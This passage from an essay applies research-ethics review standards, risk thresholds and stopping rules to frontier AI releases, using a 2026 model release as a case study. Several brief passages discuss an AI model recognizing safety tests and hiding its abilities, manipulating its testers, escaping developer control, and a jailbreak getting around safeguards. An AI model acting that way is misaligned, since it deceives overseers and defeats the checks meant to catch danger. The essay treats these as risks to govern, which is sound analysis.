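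Agencies had until mid-November 2026 to issue detailed guidance, and research institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees. The 2025 suspension continues until the guidance and the independent review body are in place.

### How the case compares with frontier AI

Some writers already treat pandemics and AI as dangers of the same order. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse*, for example, discusses them together with solar flares and super-volcanoes. Flu experiments and frontier AI have more in common with each other than with natural disasters. In both, a small number of specialists create a danger for people in every country, and some of them argue that they must build the dangerous thing to learn how to defend against it. The people who know most about the safeguards usually also have a stake in continuing. Lipsitch and Inglesby feared that prestige would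 draw laboratories in other countries into the field, and they noted that published findings stay available forever. An AI model also stays available once its developer has let people download it.

The necessity test could also apply to AI. A company that promises new medicines from a model might have to show that a less capable or more specialized one would not be enough. As with the flu experiments, the result would depend largely on whether the alternative had to do exactly the same thing or only provide the same benefit.

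The US government treats AI differently from laboratory research, even when AI is applied to biology. The 2026 policy does not ban purely computational work, including the use of software to design new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country or organization of concern. According to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the White House will instead convene a group of agencies to monitor developments. The distinction is defensible because a design on a computer infects nobody. But the advisory board's first worry in 2011 was also about information, specifically what others might do with the published papers.

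The government could pause the flu research in 2014 without a new law because it was paying for the work. It has less power over research it doesn't fund. The 2026 policy requires institutions that receive federal money for the life sciences to report their privately funded work of this kind, but it only encourages institutions without such money to follow similar procedures. According to the policy, ending all such research in the United States will take legislation. Frontier AI companies pay for most of their own work, so withholding research grants would hardly slow them down.

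Dangerous flu experiments are also easier to identify than the dangerous parts of AI training. The 2014 pause affected 18 projects, and other work on the same viruses could continue. Even so, officials and scientists have argued for more than a decade about which experiments count as dangerous, and the latest definition has also covered tuberculosis research. An AI company trains one model that can help with medicine, programming and crime, so a regulator could not stop the dangerous part of the training and let the rest go on.

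The harm from an escaped virus is also familiar. Flu pandemics have happened, so analysts know roughly what share of the world one would infect, and laboratories have kept at least some record of accidents. No comparable record exists for a catastrophe in which people lose control of an AI system. Forecasts about AI are therefore more like the long-range estimates that *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse* collects for engineered pandemics, such as the philosopher Toby Ord's 3% chance of an existential catastrophe within a century. Ord's figure is an informed judgment that nobody could check by counting accidents, whereas Lipsitch and Fouchier could at least begin to check their estimates that way.

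## Weighing the risks and benefits of a frontier AI release

Estimates of the risk from frontier AI rest on judgment and vary widely. Häggström puts the present risk of AI wiping out humanity well into double-digit percentages. He reports that in 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the risk of catastrophe at 10% to 25%. In the 2023 blog post *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave about a 2% chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction.

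All three estimates concern AI development as a whole. A board judging one release would need to know how much risk that release adds, and Anthropic describes this in words, not numbers. In its *System Card* (2026) for the models it released in September, the company raised its rating from "very low" to "low" for the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. "Low" could mean one in a million or one in a hundred, and the board's decision may depend on which.

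### Van de Poel's sixteen conditions

Van de Poel designed his framework for technologies whose benefits and risks cannot yet be assessed because people have too little experience operating them. Google Glass was experimental in this sense, while a new bridge of a familiar design is not. Such technologies pose a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. Early on, society can still change a technology but does not know its effects. Later, it knows the effects but may depend on the technology too much to change it. Van de Poel's answer is to introduce the technology gradually, watch what happens and change course when something goes wrong.

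He went through the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and section 111 of the Common Rule, and adapted their requirements into sixteen conditions.

| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 1. No other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits<br>2. Monitoring of data and risks, with attention to privacy<br>3. Ability and willingness to change or stop the experiment<br>4. Containment of risks as far as reasonably possible<br>5. Deliberate scaling up, to avoid large-scale harm and learn more<br>6. A flexible set-up that does not lock society in<br>7. No undermining of resilience |
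| Doing good | 8. A reasonable expectation of social benefits<br>9. Clear responsibilities for running, monitoring and stopping the experiment |
| Respect for autonomy | 10. Information for the subjects<br>11. Approval by democratically legitimate bodies<br>12. Influence for the subjects over the experiment<br>13. A way for subjects to withdraw |
| Justice | 14. Protection or particular benefit for vulnerable subjects, or their exclusion<br>15. A fair distribution of hazards and benefits<br>16. Reversible harm or, failing that, compensation |

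All three texts require some comparison of risks with benefits, but van de Poel left it out. He argued that comparing them requires fairly accurate knowledge of their size, which people lack about an experimental technology. In its place he kept only the eighth condition, a reasonable expectation of some good, because exposing people to unknown harm seems impermissible without one.

That condition is easy to meet. A chatbot that saves office workers a few minutes a day meets it just as fully as one that finds a cancer drug. Protection therefore depends mostly on the other conditions, which limit how much damage a mistake can do without requiring anyone to estimate how likely the mistake is. Van de Poel meant each condition as an obligation that a stronger moral reason can override, not as an item on a checklist.

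### Whether a release can meet them

A company can stop a model that runs only on computers it controls. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, but a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, prompted US export controls, and access stopped for a time. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* on July 1 that the model had returned with a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. A developer that lets people download a model loses the ability to stop it, and so fails the third condition from the day of release.

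A company can also expand access to a model in steps. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic at first thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for its Mythos model and gave access to only a handful of organizations. Less than three months later, it released a public version with safeguards. This was a real attempt to introduce the model gradually, though three months is a short time to discover rare harms.

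Expanding access gradually works best against harms that grow with the number of users. If a model gives bad medical advice, its first thousand users will probably reveal the problem before a hundred million people rely on it. But a single user may be able to make a pathogen with a model's help, and a model that escapes its developer's control may cause harm even if it has no users. Häggström points out that a model dangerously good at manipulating people could manipulate the staff who test it.

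Catastrophic harm also makes the last condition impossible to meet. Anthropic can switch off a model, but that would not end an epidemic that someone had started with its help, and if humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to compensate. Because trial and error protects people only if they survive the errors, somebody has to judge the danger of the worst harms beforehand, which van de Poel wanted to avoid.

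He might reply that catastrophic scenarios distract from more likely problems. He made that complaint about "grey goo", the idea that tiny self-copying robots might consume all the matter on the planet. That complaint holds only if the scenario is very unlikely, and people disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is.

### Häggström on who has to prove what

Häggström compares an AI company to a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, and no sane passenger would agree to it. He thinks the company has even more reason for restraint, because it does not know the probability, could kill vastly more people and has not asked them. He therefore places the burden of proof on the company, not its critics, to show convincingly before release that the risk is small.

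He does not think safety tests can show this. Testers can try only a small part of what users will do, and people kept discovering new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its release. A model may also recognize a test and hide what it can do, so the results are reliable only if the model is not deceiving its testers, which is part of what they are trying to find out.

In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic attempts the kind of demonstration Häggström asks for. The chapter on misalignment argues for eight claims, including that "expected harm from known misalignment is low" and that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behavior generally is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports the latter claim with four arguments, two of which conclude only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". Several weak arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they would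 not all fail for the same reason. If a model behaved well because it recognized its tests, more than one of the four arguments could be undermined, and Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its assessment.

It seems fair to put the burden of proof on developers, since they know more about their models than anyone else and expect to profit from them. One objection is that they could never meet it. Some effects of a model appear only when millions of people use it, so requiring complete evidence before release would amount to a ban. But drug makers bear a similar burden, and regulators let them meet it in stages without requiring certainty.

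The bigger gap in Häggström's position is that he does not define "small". He accepts that a risk of one in 10<sup>30</sup> would not matter and thinks the present risk is far too high, but he declines to set a limit between them, which a regulator would have to do.

### Aaronson's 2%

Aaronson's "Faust parameter" is the chance of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions, and he wrote that it might be as high as 0.02. Some readers mistook this for his estimate of the danger from AI, which he then also put at around 2%. He thought humanity already faced a much greater than 2% chance of catastrophe this century from causes such as nuclear war, and that AI was at least as likely to play a central role in saving humanity as to cause a catastrophe. He favored continuing AI research "with extreme caution".

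Aaronson's Faust parameter is the risk to human life he would accept in exchange for knowledge, and review boards would find it far too high. Even the most dangerous kind of living organ donation carries only a quarter of that risk, and those donors volunteer to save a particular patient. Aaronson, who was working at OpenAI at the time, can accept a risk to himself for the sake of great answers, but most of the other people at risk have never been asked, and many may not care about the questions.

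His comparison of AI's chance of destroying humanity with its chance of saving it is a better argument. If AI has a 2% chance of destroying humanity and a 3% chance of saving it from something else, developing AI makes survival more likely. But both figures are guesses, and a small difference between two guesses is less reliable than either. A slower program might also keep most of the chance of rescue with less danger. The net risks test would compare the fast program with the slower one as well as with having no AI at all.

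Häggström replies that a 2% limit becomes absurd if every developer applies it to every release. Aaronson did not propose using it that way, but a regulator looking for a limit could easily make that mistake.

### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. An operation might kill the patient at once, but without it he will die fairly soon anyway. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, aging and other causes. A superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure disease and reverse aging. This would be a direct benefit, because everyone whom AI endangers would also stand to gain from it. Boards accept much greater risks from a procedure that may save the patient's own life, as in early cancer trials.

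Bostrom's simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, they would live another 1,400 years on average. With a probability *x* that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy if

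(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%.

The result depends heavily on those 1,400 years. If a successful launch gave people only 20 more years, the cut-off would fall from 97% to 33%. It would also fall if people cared less about the distant future. If they discounted each future year by 3%, a rate Bostrom uses in later models, and each year of life were as good after the launch as before, the cut-off would be about 44%. That is still far above any risk a review board would accept for healthy people.

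Bostrom then allows for waiting while researchers make the technology safer. In an invented example, 2.5% of people die each year, and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining launch risk each year. If the risk starts at 50%, launching now gives a person a 50% chance of reaching the new era. Waiting a year raises this to 53.6%, because the risk falls to 45% and 97.5% of people live through the year. Waiting keeps helping until the risk has fallen to about 20%, which takes nine years. After that, the deaths during another year of waiting outweigh the lives saved by the lower risk.

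In many of Bostrom's own scenarios, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers learn most about safety once they have the system. This weakens the case for a quick release. Similarly, a surgeon would impose an unnecessary risk by operating today on a patient who will probably live until next year, when the operation will be much safer.

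In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström accepts that superintelligence could greatly extend life if it did what people wanted. He objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, consent and what people actually want. He thinks most people would be appalled to hear that a chance of living to 1,000 could justify even a 1% risk of everyone being killed in 2030. Häggström was 58 when he wrote this, an age at which people would be relatively impatient under Bostrom's model.

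Bostrom concedes some of this, saying that his analysis does not by itself imply any policy and that he plans to consider future generations separately. In a comment under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the discussion site LessWrong, he wrote that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct approach. He also recognizes that people's interests conflict. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and may not live to see a later launch, so they have less reason to wait than people who are young and comfortable.

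The comparison with surgery fails because of this conflict. Each heart patient can decide about his own operation, but a launch would affect everyone at once, including healthy children. An 80-year-old with cancer might reasonably want the launch this year, and a board could respect her choice if it affected nobody else. The board would find it much harder to approve the same risk for her granddaughter.

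The argument is also about superintelligence, and no single earlier release would give anyone 1,400 years. A company that credits its latest model with a share of the eventual cures should also count a share of the eventual danger. Otherwise it commits Wendler's "fallacy of the package deal" by using the benefits of the whole program to justify the risks of one step.

### Risk to one person and risk to everyone

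A one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people is a small risk to each person, but it amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, as Häggström calculated. The table extends the calculation to two higher risks. It also shows how long it takes for that many people to die at Bostrom's rate of 170,000 deaths a day, and the chance of at least one catastrophe if 35 releases each carry that risk independently.

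| Chance that one release kills everyone | Expected deaths | Time in which as many people die anyway | Chance of catastrophe over 35 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | 68 minutes | 0.0035% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | 47 days | 3.4% |
| 2% | 160 million | 2.6 years | 51% |

The third column shows roughly how large the benefit would have to be. If AI will one day prevent all the deaths that Bostrom counts, a release with a one-in-a-million risk would have to bring that day forward by just over an hour to save more lives than it is expected to take. A release with a 2% risk would have to bring it forward by more than two and a half years. The comparison favors AI because it assumes that the cures will work for everyone and gives no weight to people not yet born. Häggström mentions Bostrom's older estimate that 10<sup>16</sup> people could still live on Earth. If they count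 equally, even the smallest risk in the table means an expected loss of 10 billion lives. Häggström calls this argument an impractical detour, since the people alive now are reason enough to worry.

The last column shows how a limit that seems tolerable for one release becomes intolerable over many. The chance of surviving one release is 98%, so the chance of surviving 35 is 0.98^35, or about 49%. Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 about eleven weeks apart. Seven companies working at that pace would reach 35 releases in little more than a year.

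The releases are probably not independent, however. If the danger depends on one unknown fact, such as whether present training methods can produce a model that hides hostile aims, many releases may be safe or dangerous together. In the extreme case, where all 35 releases share the same outcome, the total risk stays at 2%. But the models also become more capable, so the risk of each release could rise, and a safe release last year is only limited evidence that a stronger model this year is safe.

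A board that looks only at the risk to each person does not multiply that risk by the number of people exposed. Because it judges one protocol at a time, it also does not add up the risks of successive releases. A regulator could correct this by limiting the combined risk of all releases. For the combined risk of 35 independent releases to stay below 2%, each release could carry a risk of no more than about 1 in 1,700.

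### The release of Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model, on November 9, 2026. Anyone can use Fable, but its safeguards restrict work in biology and cybersecurity. Organizations in those fields can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards. A board could take its evidence from Anthropic's release announcement, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), and its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. It could also use the company's safety tests, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes and criticizes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

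| | Published evidence | Question for the board |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | Large software migrations; three working electronic devices; two solved problems in black hole physics; a formalized proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours | How much of this could existing models do? |
| Risk of misuse | Anthropic names wide-reaching cyberattacks and dangerous bioweapons | How likely is an attack, and how many people would it harm? |
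| Risk of misalignment | "Low" | What probability does that mean? |
| Safeguards | Filters send many biology and cybersecurity requests to less capable models; Anthropic keeps conversations for 30 days by default for safety monitoring | How often does a determined attacker get through? |
| Restricted access | Organizations must apply for Mythos | Could a dangerous applicant pass the vetting? |

The benefits look smaller once the board compares the model with what people could already use. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode, a programming test, up from Fable 5.1's 32.4%. But Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5.5, which the company recommends for most everyday work, had already reached 45.5%. The gain over Opus 5.5 was larger on the Remote Labor Index, a test of knowledge work, where Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% and Opus 5.5 scored 21.3%. Test scores do not measure how much people's lives improve, so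 the board would also want evidence of that, especially in medicine.

The evidence on biological misuse is mixed. In one exercise, teams used Mythos 5.2 on a problem involving bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Of the 16 participants, 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. But no team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how original its ideas were. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model does not reach the company's higher threshold for biological danger. He is less sure that the tests would give advance warning of a model that does.

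He tentatively accepts the "low" rating for misalignment but disputes Anthropic's judgment about AI that speeds up AI research. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, estimated that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as three. The board would have trouble deciding whether to count this speedup as a benefit or a risk, because faster research brings Bostrom's cures closer but leaves less time to make the next model safe.

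### Whether developers weigh benefits

Anthropic's published thresholds measure danger. A model reaches the lower biological threshold if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to make a new weapon. None of the eight claims about misalignment in the August report concerns benefits. OpenAI's original 2023 Preparedness Framework, as Häggström describes it, also rated only danger. The company scored a model in four areas, took the worst score as the overall rating, and used that rating to decide whether it could release the model.

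The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, takes a similar approach. Companies that sign it go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They must define levels of risk mainly by what the model can do, rather than by its potential benefits.

Anthropic does weigh benefits when it decides how strict to make its safeguards. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company knowingly blocked many legitimate questions because misuse could be catastrophic. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published when Fable 5 launched in June, says Anthropic made the safeguards strict so that it could release the model "both safely and quickly". They affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic was comparing risks with benefits in these decisions, but to determine how to release the model rather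 than whether to release it.

Under a limit on how dangerous a model can be, a company that expects to profit cannot excuse a serious risk by exaggerating the benefits, as it could if risks were weighed against benefits. But a model that stays below the limit does not need to benefit anyone, whereas a review board would reject even a small risk that served no purpose.

### The verdict under three standards

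Any verdict on the November release depends on several assumptions:

1. The Common Rule and the Declaration of Helsinki apply, although neither was written for commercial AI.
2. The release counts as research. Users whose conversations Anthropic studies are its subjects, and everyone else is a bystander.
3. Anthropic has reported its tests accurately.
4. The chance that the release causes a catastrophe lies somewhere between one in a million and 2%. This range is for illustration, and the published evidence does not establish it.

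A board that read the Common Rule literally could find the risks of the release reasonable. It would weigh the risks to users, such as bad advice and leaked conversations, against the help users get and the knowledge Anthropic gains. It would ignore bystanders, who are most of the people the release might kill, and the long-range effects clause would probably exclude attacks by people who misuse the model. The board could still count the danger that the model itself harms users while Anthropic is studying the release, but if it accepted the "low" rating, it probably would not refuse approval on that ground. Anthropic would still need the users' informed consent or a valid waiver.

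A committee applying the Declaration of Helsinki should withhold approval until it has better evidence, because "low" risk could mean a one-in-a-million chance of death or a 2% chance. If the chance were one in a million, the committee could reasonably find that the importance of better tools for science and software outweighs the risk to participants, as paragraph 16 requires. But no plausible benefit to users from an update ten weeks after the previous version would justify a 2% chance of death. If the committee also counts the rest of the world as a group at risk under paragraph 17, it has even more reason to ask for a number, or at least for an upper limit that outside experts find credible.

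Van de Poel's framework can be applied without that number. The release meets the condition on social benefits, and Anthropic monitors use and can withdraw the model. The release only partly meets the condition on scaling up. Anthropic introduced this class of model in stages, but 5.2 was considerably stronger than the model people had been using, and it became available to everyone at once. No democratically legitimate body approved the release on behalf of the people at risk, and nonusers cannot withdraw from a catastrophe or expect compensation for it.

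The general release fails on these grounds unless Anthropic can show a moral reason strong enough to override the unmet conditions. The benefits Anthropic has published do not seem strong enough, since most users could have kept working with Opus 5.5 for a few more months. A limited release to vetted organizations, with public approval and a fixed period of study before anyone else got access, would come much closer to passing. But it would delay the benefits for everyone else and still not protect people from a catastrophe that a single user could cause.

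## Who reviews the risks and who can stop the work

No review board could have enforced these verdicts on Fable 5.2. A board can enforce its verdict on a clinical trial because other institutions act on that verdict. A university that runs a study its board has rejected may lose federal funding, and the FDA may disregard the results of a drug trial that no board approved.

### What gives a board its power

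*A World Health Organization tool for assessing research ethics oversight systems* (Coleman, Khadem and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 48 indicators for checking whether a country's review system works. Several concern the power and independence of review committees. The law should require review before researchers recruit anyone, and should let a committee suspend or end a study that no longer meets the conditions for approval. Nobody should be able to overrule a refusal unless a regulator or court finds that the committee abused its authority. Members should serve fixed terms and keep their seats unless they seriously breach their duties. The committee's funding should give it no financial reason to approve or reject a particular study.

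American review boards can refuse and suspend studies, but federal rules do not give their members fixed terms. The rules bar members with a conflicting interest from a review, but they do not address conflicts that the whole board shares. A university's board belongs to the institution that would receive the grant, and an independent board depends on fees from the companies whose studies it reviews. Review is also only partly mandatory in the United States, because no federal law requires it for privately funded studies that fall outside the FDA's rules.

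Boards must still review riskier studies every year, although the 2018 Common Rule dropped this requirement for most minimal-risk studies. In a trial of a dangerous drug, patients could be harmed between annual reviews, and the board usually does not see how each group of patients is doing.

### Data monitoring committees and stopping rules

In many large trials, a data monitoring committee compares the treatment groups while the trial is still running. The committee is a small group of doctors and statisticians who are independent of the researchers. The doctors treating the patients often don't know who is getting which drug.

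The committee needs to set its stopping rule before it sees any results, because early differences are often due to chance. Suppose a drug has no effect, and the committee checks the results five times, each time using the usual standard of a difference so large that chance alone would produce it only 5% of the time. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published a rule in 1979 that keeps this overall chance at 5% by requiring much stronger evidence early on. At the first of five checks, the difference must be so large that chance would produce it only about 5 times in a million. At the last, a difference that chance would produce about 4 times in 100 is enough. Committees often accept weaker evidence for stopping a trial that seems to be hurting people than one that seems to be helping them.

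One trial in the Women's Health Initiative, a large US government study, stopped early under such a rule. Its investigators reported the results in *JAMA* in 2002. They had assigned 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 to take either a placebo or a combination of two hormones, estrogen and progestin. Doctors were already prescribing the combination to millions of women, partly in the hope of preventing heart disease. The monitoring plan set a limit for breast cancer, the harm the researchers most expected. It also included a "global index" that combined the main harms and benefits to show whether the hormones were doing more harm than good overall.

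In 2000 and 2001 the committee had the researchers tell participants about a small increase in heart attacks, strokes and blood clots. It let the trial continue because the overall balance was still uncertain. In May 2002 the number of breast cancer cases crossed the limit, and the global index also pointed to harm. For every 10,000 women who took the hormones for a year, 8 more developed breast cancer than in the placebo group, 7 more had heart disease, 8 more had strokes and 8 more had clots in the lungs. Six fewer had colorectal cancer and 5 fewer broke a hip. The trial stopped after an average of 5.2 years of follow-up instead of the planned 8.5.

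The risk to each woman was small, about 19 extra serious events per 10,000 women a year on the global index. Nobody could have detected it without a placebo group, because 30 in 10,000 women were getting breast cancer each year anyway.

A monitoring committee usually only advises the sponsor, which decides whether to stop the study. The review board, the sponsor and the institution can each suspend a study. When an institution reports a suspension, HHS's research protection office often has to ask who ordered it, according to an April 2026 HHS newsletter.

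### How differently boards judge the same risk

A board can approve a research procedure that offers a child no direct benefit only if its risk is minimal or a "minor increase" over minimal. Seema Shah, who later chaired the Zika panel, studied how boards apply this limit. For *How Do Institutional Review Boards Apply the Federal Risk and Benefit Standards* (2004), Shah, Whittle and colleagues telephoned 188 board chairs and asked them to classify procedures performed on healthy 11-year-olds only for research.

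| Procedure | Minimal risk | Minor increase | More than a minor increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One blood sample | 81% | 17% | 1% |
| MRI scan without sedation | 48% | 35% | 9% |
| Confidential survey about sexual activity | 44% | 29% | 19% |
| Allergy skin test | 23% | 43% | 27% |
| Electromyography, a test of muscles and nerves | 9% | 44% | 41% |
| Drug study with a 1 in 100,000 risk of death and no other harm | 7% | 30% | 59% |
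| Lumbar puncture without sedation | 2% | 16% | 78% |

Not all the rows add up to 100%, partly because some chairs did not know. Two chairs picked at random would disagree nearly half the time about whether a board could approve the drug study. The definition of minimal risk should have helped, since it refers to the risks of daily life. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate that a child has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying on a car trip across town at rush hour. By that estimate, the drug study is no more dangerous than the car trip, yet most chairs would have had to reject it.

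The chairs also disagreed about benefits. Sixty percent would count extra psychological counseling as a direct benefit, although it was not part of the research, and 10% would count payment, which official guidance excludes.

The telephone survey probably exaggerates the disagreement, because the chairs answered alone, without a protocol to read or colleagues to correct them. But they disagreed about the drug study even though the question gave them the exact probability of death, which a real board rarely has.

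### The fictitious device

In *Human Subjects Research*, Kutz (2009) told the US Congress how the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs, tested three independent boards. The GAO sent them a plan to study a medical device for women recovering from surgery. It had invented the device, the company that made it and a researcher with a forged medical license. One board approved the study unanimously after minor edits, and its minutes described the plan as "probably very safe". The board did not check the company's false claim that the FDA had cleared the device, which a search of the FDA's public database would have exposed. The second board asked for the results of the animal tests that the plan mentioned, and an employee later called the plan "junk". A member of the third board called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

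Three boards are too few to estimate how often boards fail, and GAO had picked ones that asked for little paperwork at the start. Two of the three did their job, but a company needs only one approval, so it can look for a lenient board. Coast, the board that approved the device, had approved all 356 plans it reviewed in five years, according to PharmaTimes' *IRB system flaws exposed at US Congressional hearing*. A perfect approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since reviewers can make a study safer without rejecting it, as Stanford's Ethics and Society Review tried to do.

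GAO also set up a fake board, which had no medical expertise and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company asked it to approve a new site for a trial involving surgery. The trial was privately funded and did not test an FDA-regulated product, so the board could legally have approved the site without registering with any agency. GAO registered the board with HHS anyway, using an online form. HHS officials told Kutz that they did not check whether the information on these forms was true.

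### Who checks the boards

By 2023 HHS and the FDA oversaw about 2,300 review boards in the United States. In GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), officials at OHRP, the HHS research protection office, said they aimed to make three or four routine inspections a year. The FDA averaged 133 a year. At that rate, the agencies would need about 17 years to inspect every board, even if they never inspected the same one twice.

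Independent boards reviewed 25% of the research on investigational drugs in 2012 and 48% in 2021. There are now fewer of these boards, partly because private equity firms have invested in them and merged them. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Government Watchdog Report Reveals Conflicts of Interest and Flawed Oversight* (2023) argued that these takeovers had made conflicts of interest worse. The FDA found that independent boards made up less than 5% of the boards it selected for inspection in 2023 and 2024. It now plans to inspect each independent board at least every five years.

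More inspections would show whether boards follow the rules, but not whether following them protects anyone. GAO found that neither agency had assessed this, and recommended that they work out how to do so. In October 2024 the agencies held a public webinar, which Salim (2025) summarizes in *OHRP and FDA Webinar Summary and Resources*. The speakers considered checking studies after approval, having boards review each other, asking participants about their experience, and studying how boards deliberate. Each method has problems. For example, a participant may have a bad experience because the researchers ignored the plan the board approved, which is not the board's fault. The sociologist Laura Stark pointed out that boards often decide the same case differently because each follows its own earlier decisions. A board can therefore be fair to its own researchers while disagreeing with another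 board. The speakers ended by calling for agreement on what "effectiveness" means.

Boards currently measure mostly speed, according to *Effectiveness vs Efficiency*, a page from AEREO, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania that studies boards. Relias Media's *Participant Protection Is IRBs' Mission, but Difficult to Measure* describes interviews in which board directors named staff qualifications, compliance and helping research along as core elements of quality, but did not name protecting participants or thoughtful review. *Resources to aid ethical review of clinical studies* finds no established measure of how well ethics committees work.

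One could at least judge a board's written reasons. *Ethical Opinions in Research Ethics Committees* lists common faults, such as citing principles at the start of an opinion and never connecting them to its conclusions. Checking for these faults would catch careless reasoning but not a well-argued mistake.

The government has since lost much of its capacity for this work. Holland & Knight (2025) reported the end of SACHRP, the advisory committee whose views on bystanders appeared earlier. Molly Klote became OHRP's director in early 2025 and lost the job that July in wider cuts to the federal workforce. *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule* (Defino, 2025) describes her plans. NIH had verbally agreed to pay for audits of its research that would not wait for a complaint, but the plan stopped when the official who had agreed retired. The Department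 of Veterans Affairs had agreed to fund a post for testing whether parts of the Common Rule work. Klote pointed out that agencies can waive parts of the rule, so they could run randomized trials of different kinds of review. Such trials would provide better evidence about boards than any available so far.

### Whether review costs more than it saves

Carl Schneider, a law professor, argues in *The Censor's Hand* (2015) that the whole system of review boards does more harm than good. In his view, research is not especially dangerous, nobody has shown that boards make it safer, and boards delay or distort studies that would save lives. Simon Whitney, a doctor and lawyer, makes a similar case in *From Oversight to Overkill* (2023). In 2011 the two proposed estimating how many deaths review causes. For example, if a new treatment would save 4,000 people a year and review delays it by three months,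 1,000 people die whom the treatment would have saved.

Critics often cite a project that Peter Pronovost of Johns Hopkins University led in Michigan. Intensive care units adopted five simple precautions, including hand washing, to prevent infections from catheters in large veins. Within 18 months, the average rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 days of catheter use to 1.4. In 2007 OHRP decided that the project was research and should have had full board review and consent, and the team stopped collecting data. OHRP let the work resume in early 2008, after public protest, but it had already delayed a project that posed little risk to patients.

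Defenders of review reply that the critics count its harms but leave out most of its benefits. When a board makes a trial safer, nobody can count the injuries it prevented, and researchers who expect review may never propose their most dangerous ideas. Critics who count the lives lost to delay also assume that the delayed treatment works, but many experimental treatments fail and some are harmful. Delay does harm in those cases too, however. If review had delayed the hormone trial by a year, doctors would have prescribed the combination for another year without knowing its risks.

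The critics are right that they should not bear the whole burden of proof, because a system this expensive should have evidence that it works. Their case is strongest for low-risk studies like Pronovost's and much weaker where a mistake could kill many people, because review by even an imperfect reviewer may then be worth a delay of some months. Klote herself wanted to deregulate and streamline the Common Rule, but only after collecting data.

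### Who does this work for frontier AI

Some AI companies have committees for research with human participants. *Human Participants in AI Research* (McKee, 2023) mentions Microsoft Research's program, which dates from 2013, and Google DeepMind's committee, which dates from 2019. McKee, a researcher at Google DeepMind, used a language model to read the papers from two leading AI conferences between 2021 and 2023. He found that only about 26% of those with human participants reported independent ethical review, with 54% at one conference and 10% at the other. Some authors may have had a review without reporting it, but reporting such reviews is routine in psychology.

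A few committees can also stop a release. In 2025, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had four members and was led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter. When OpenAI restructured that October, Delaware's attorney general announced terms under which the committee could halt the release of a model, even one that met the company's own risk thresholds. This power is close to a review board's power to refuse a study. But the committee's members come from the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and the nonprofit owned about a quarter of the company. Under the World Health Organization's tool, this would count as a financial incentive to approve.

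Mollen says research ethics review differs from a company's own ethics committee in three ways. Someone outside the company imposes it, it can be mandatory, and it can decide whether the research goes ahead. OpenAI's committee has the third feature, and the agreement with the attorney general partly gives it the other two. Most company committees have none of them, because the chief executive who set one up can change its powers or dissolve it.

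The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has no stake in a model's commercial success and employs people who can test it thoroughly. But it has no legal power to refuse a release, and it depends on companies for access to their models. A critical report may persuade a company to wait, but if it doesn't, the institute can do little more than publish the report.

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model after release, and it has been able to enforce such orders since August 2026. It does not approve these models beforehand. The US government can also interrupt access, as it did in June when it used export controls against Fable 5, but it was responding to a discovered weakness rather than applying a stopping rule agreed in advance.

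### European rules for real-world tests

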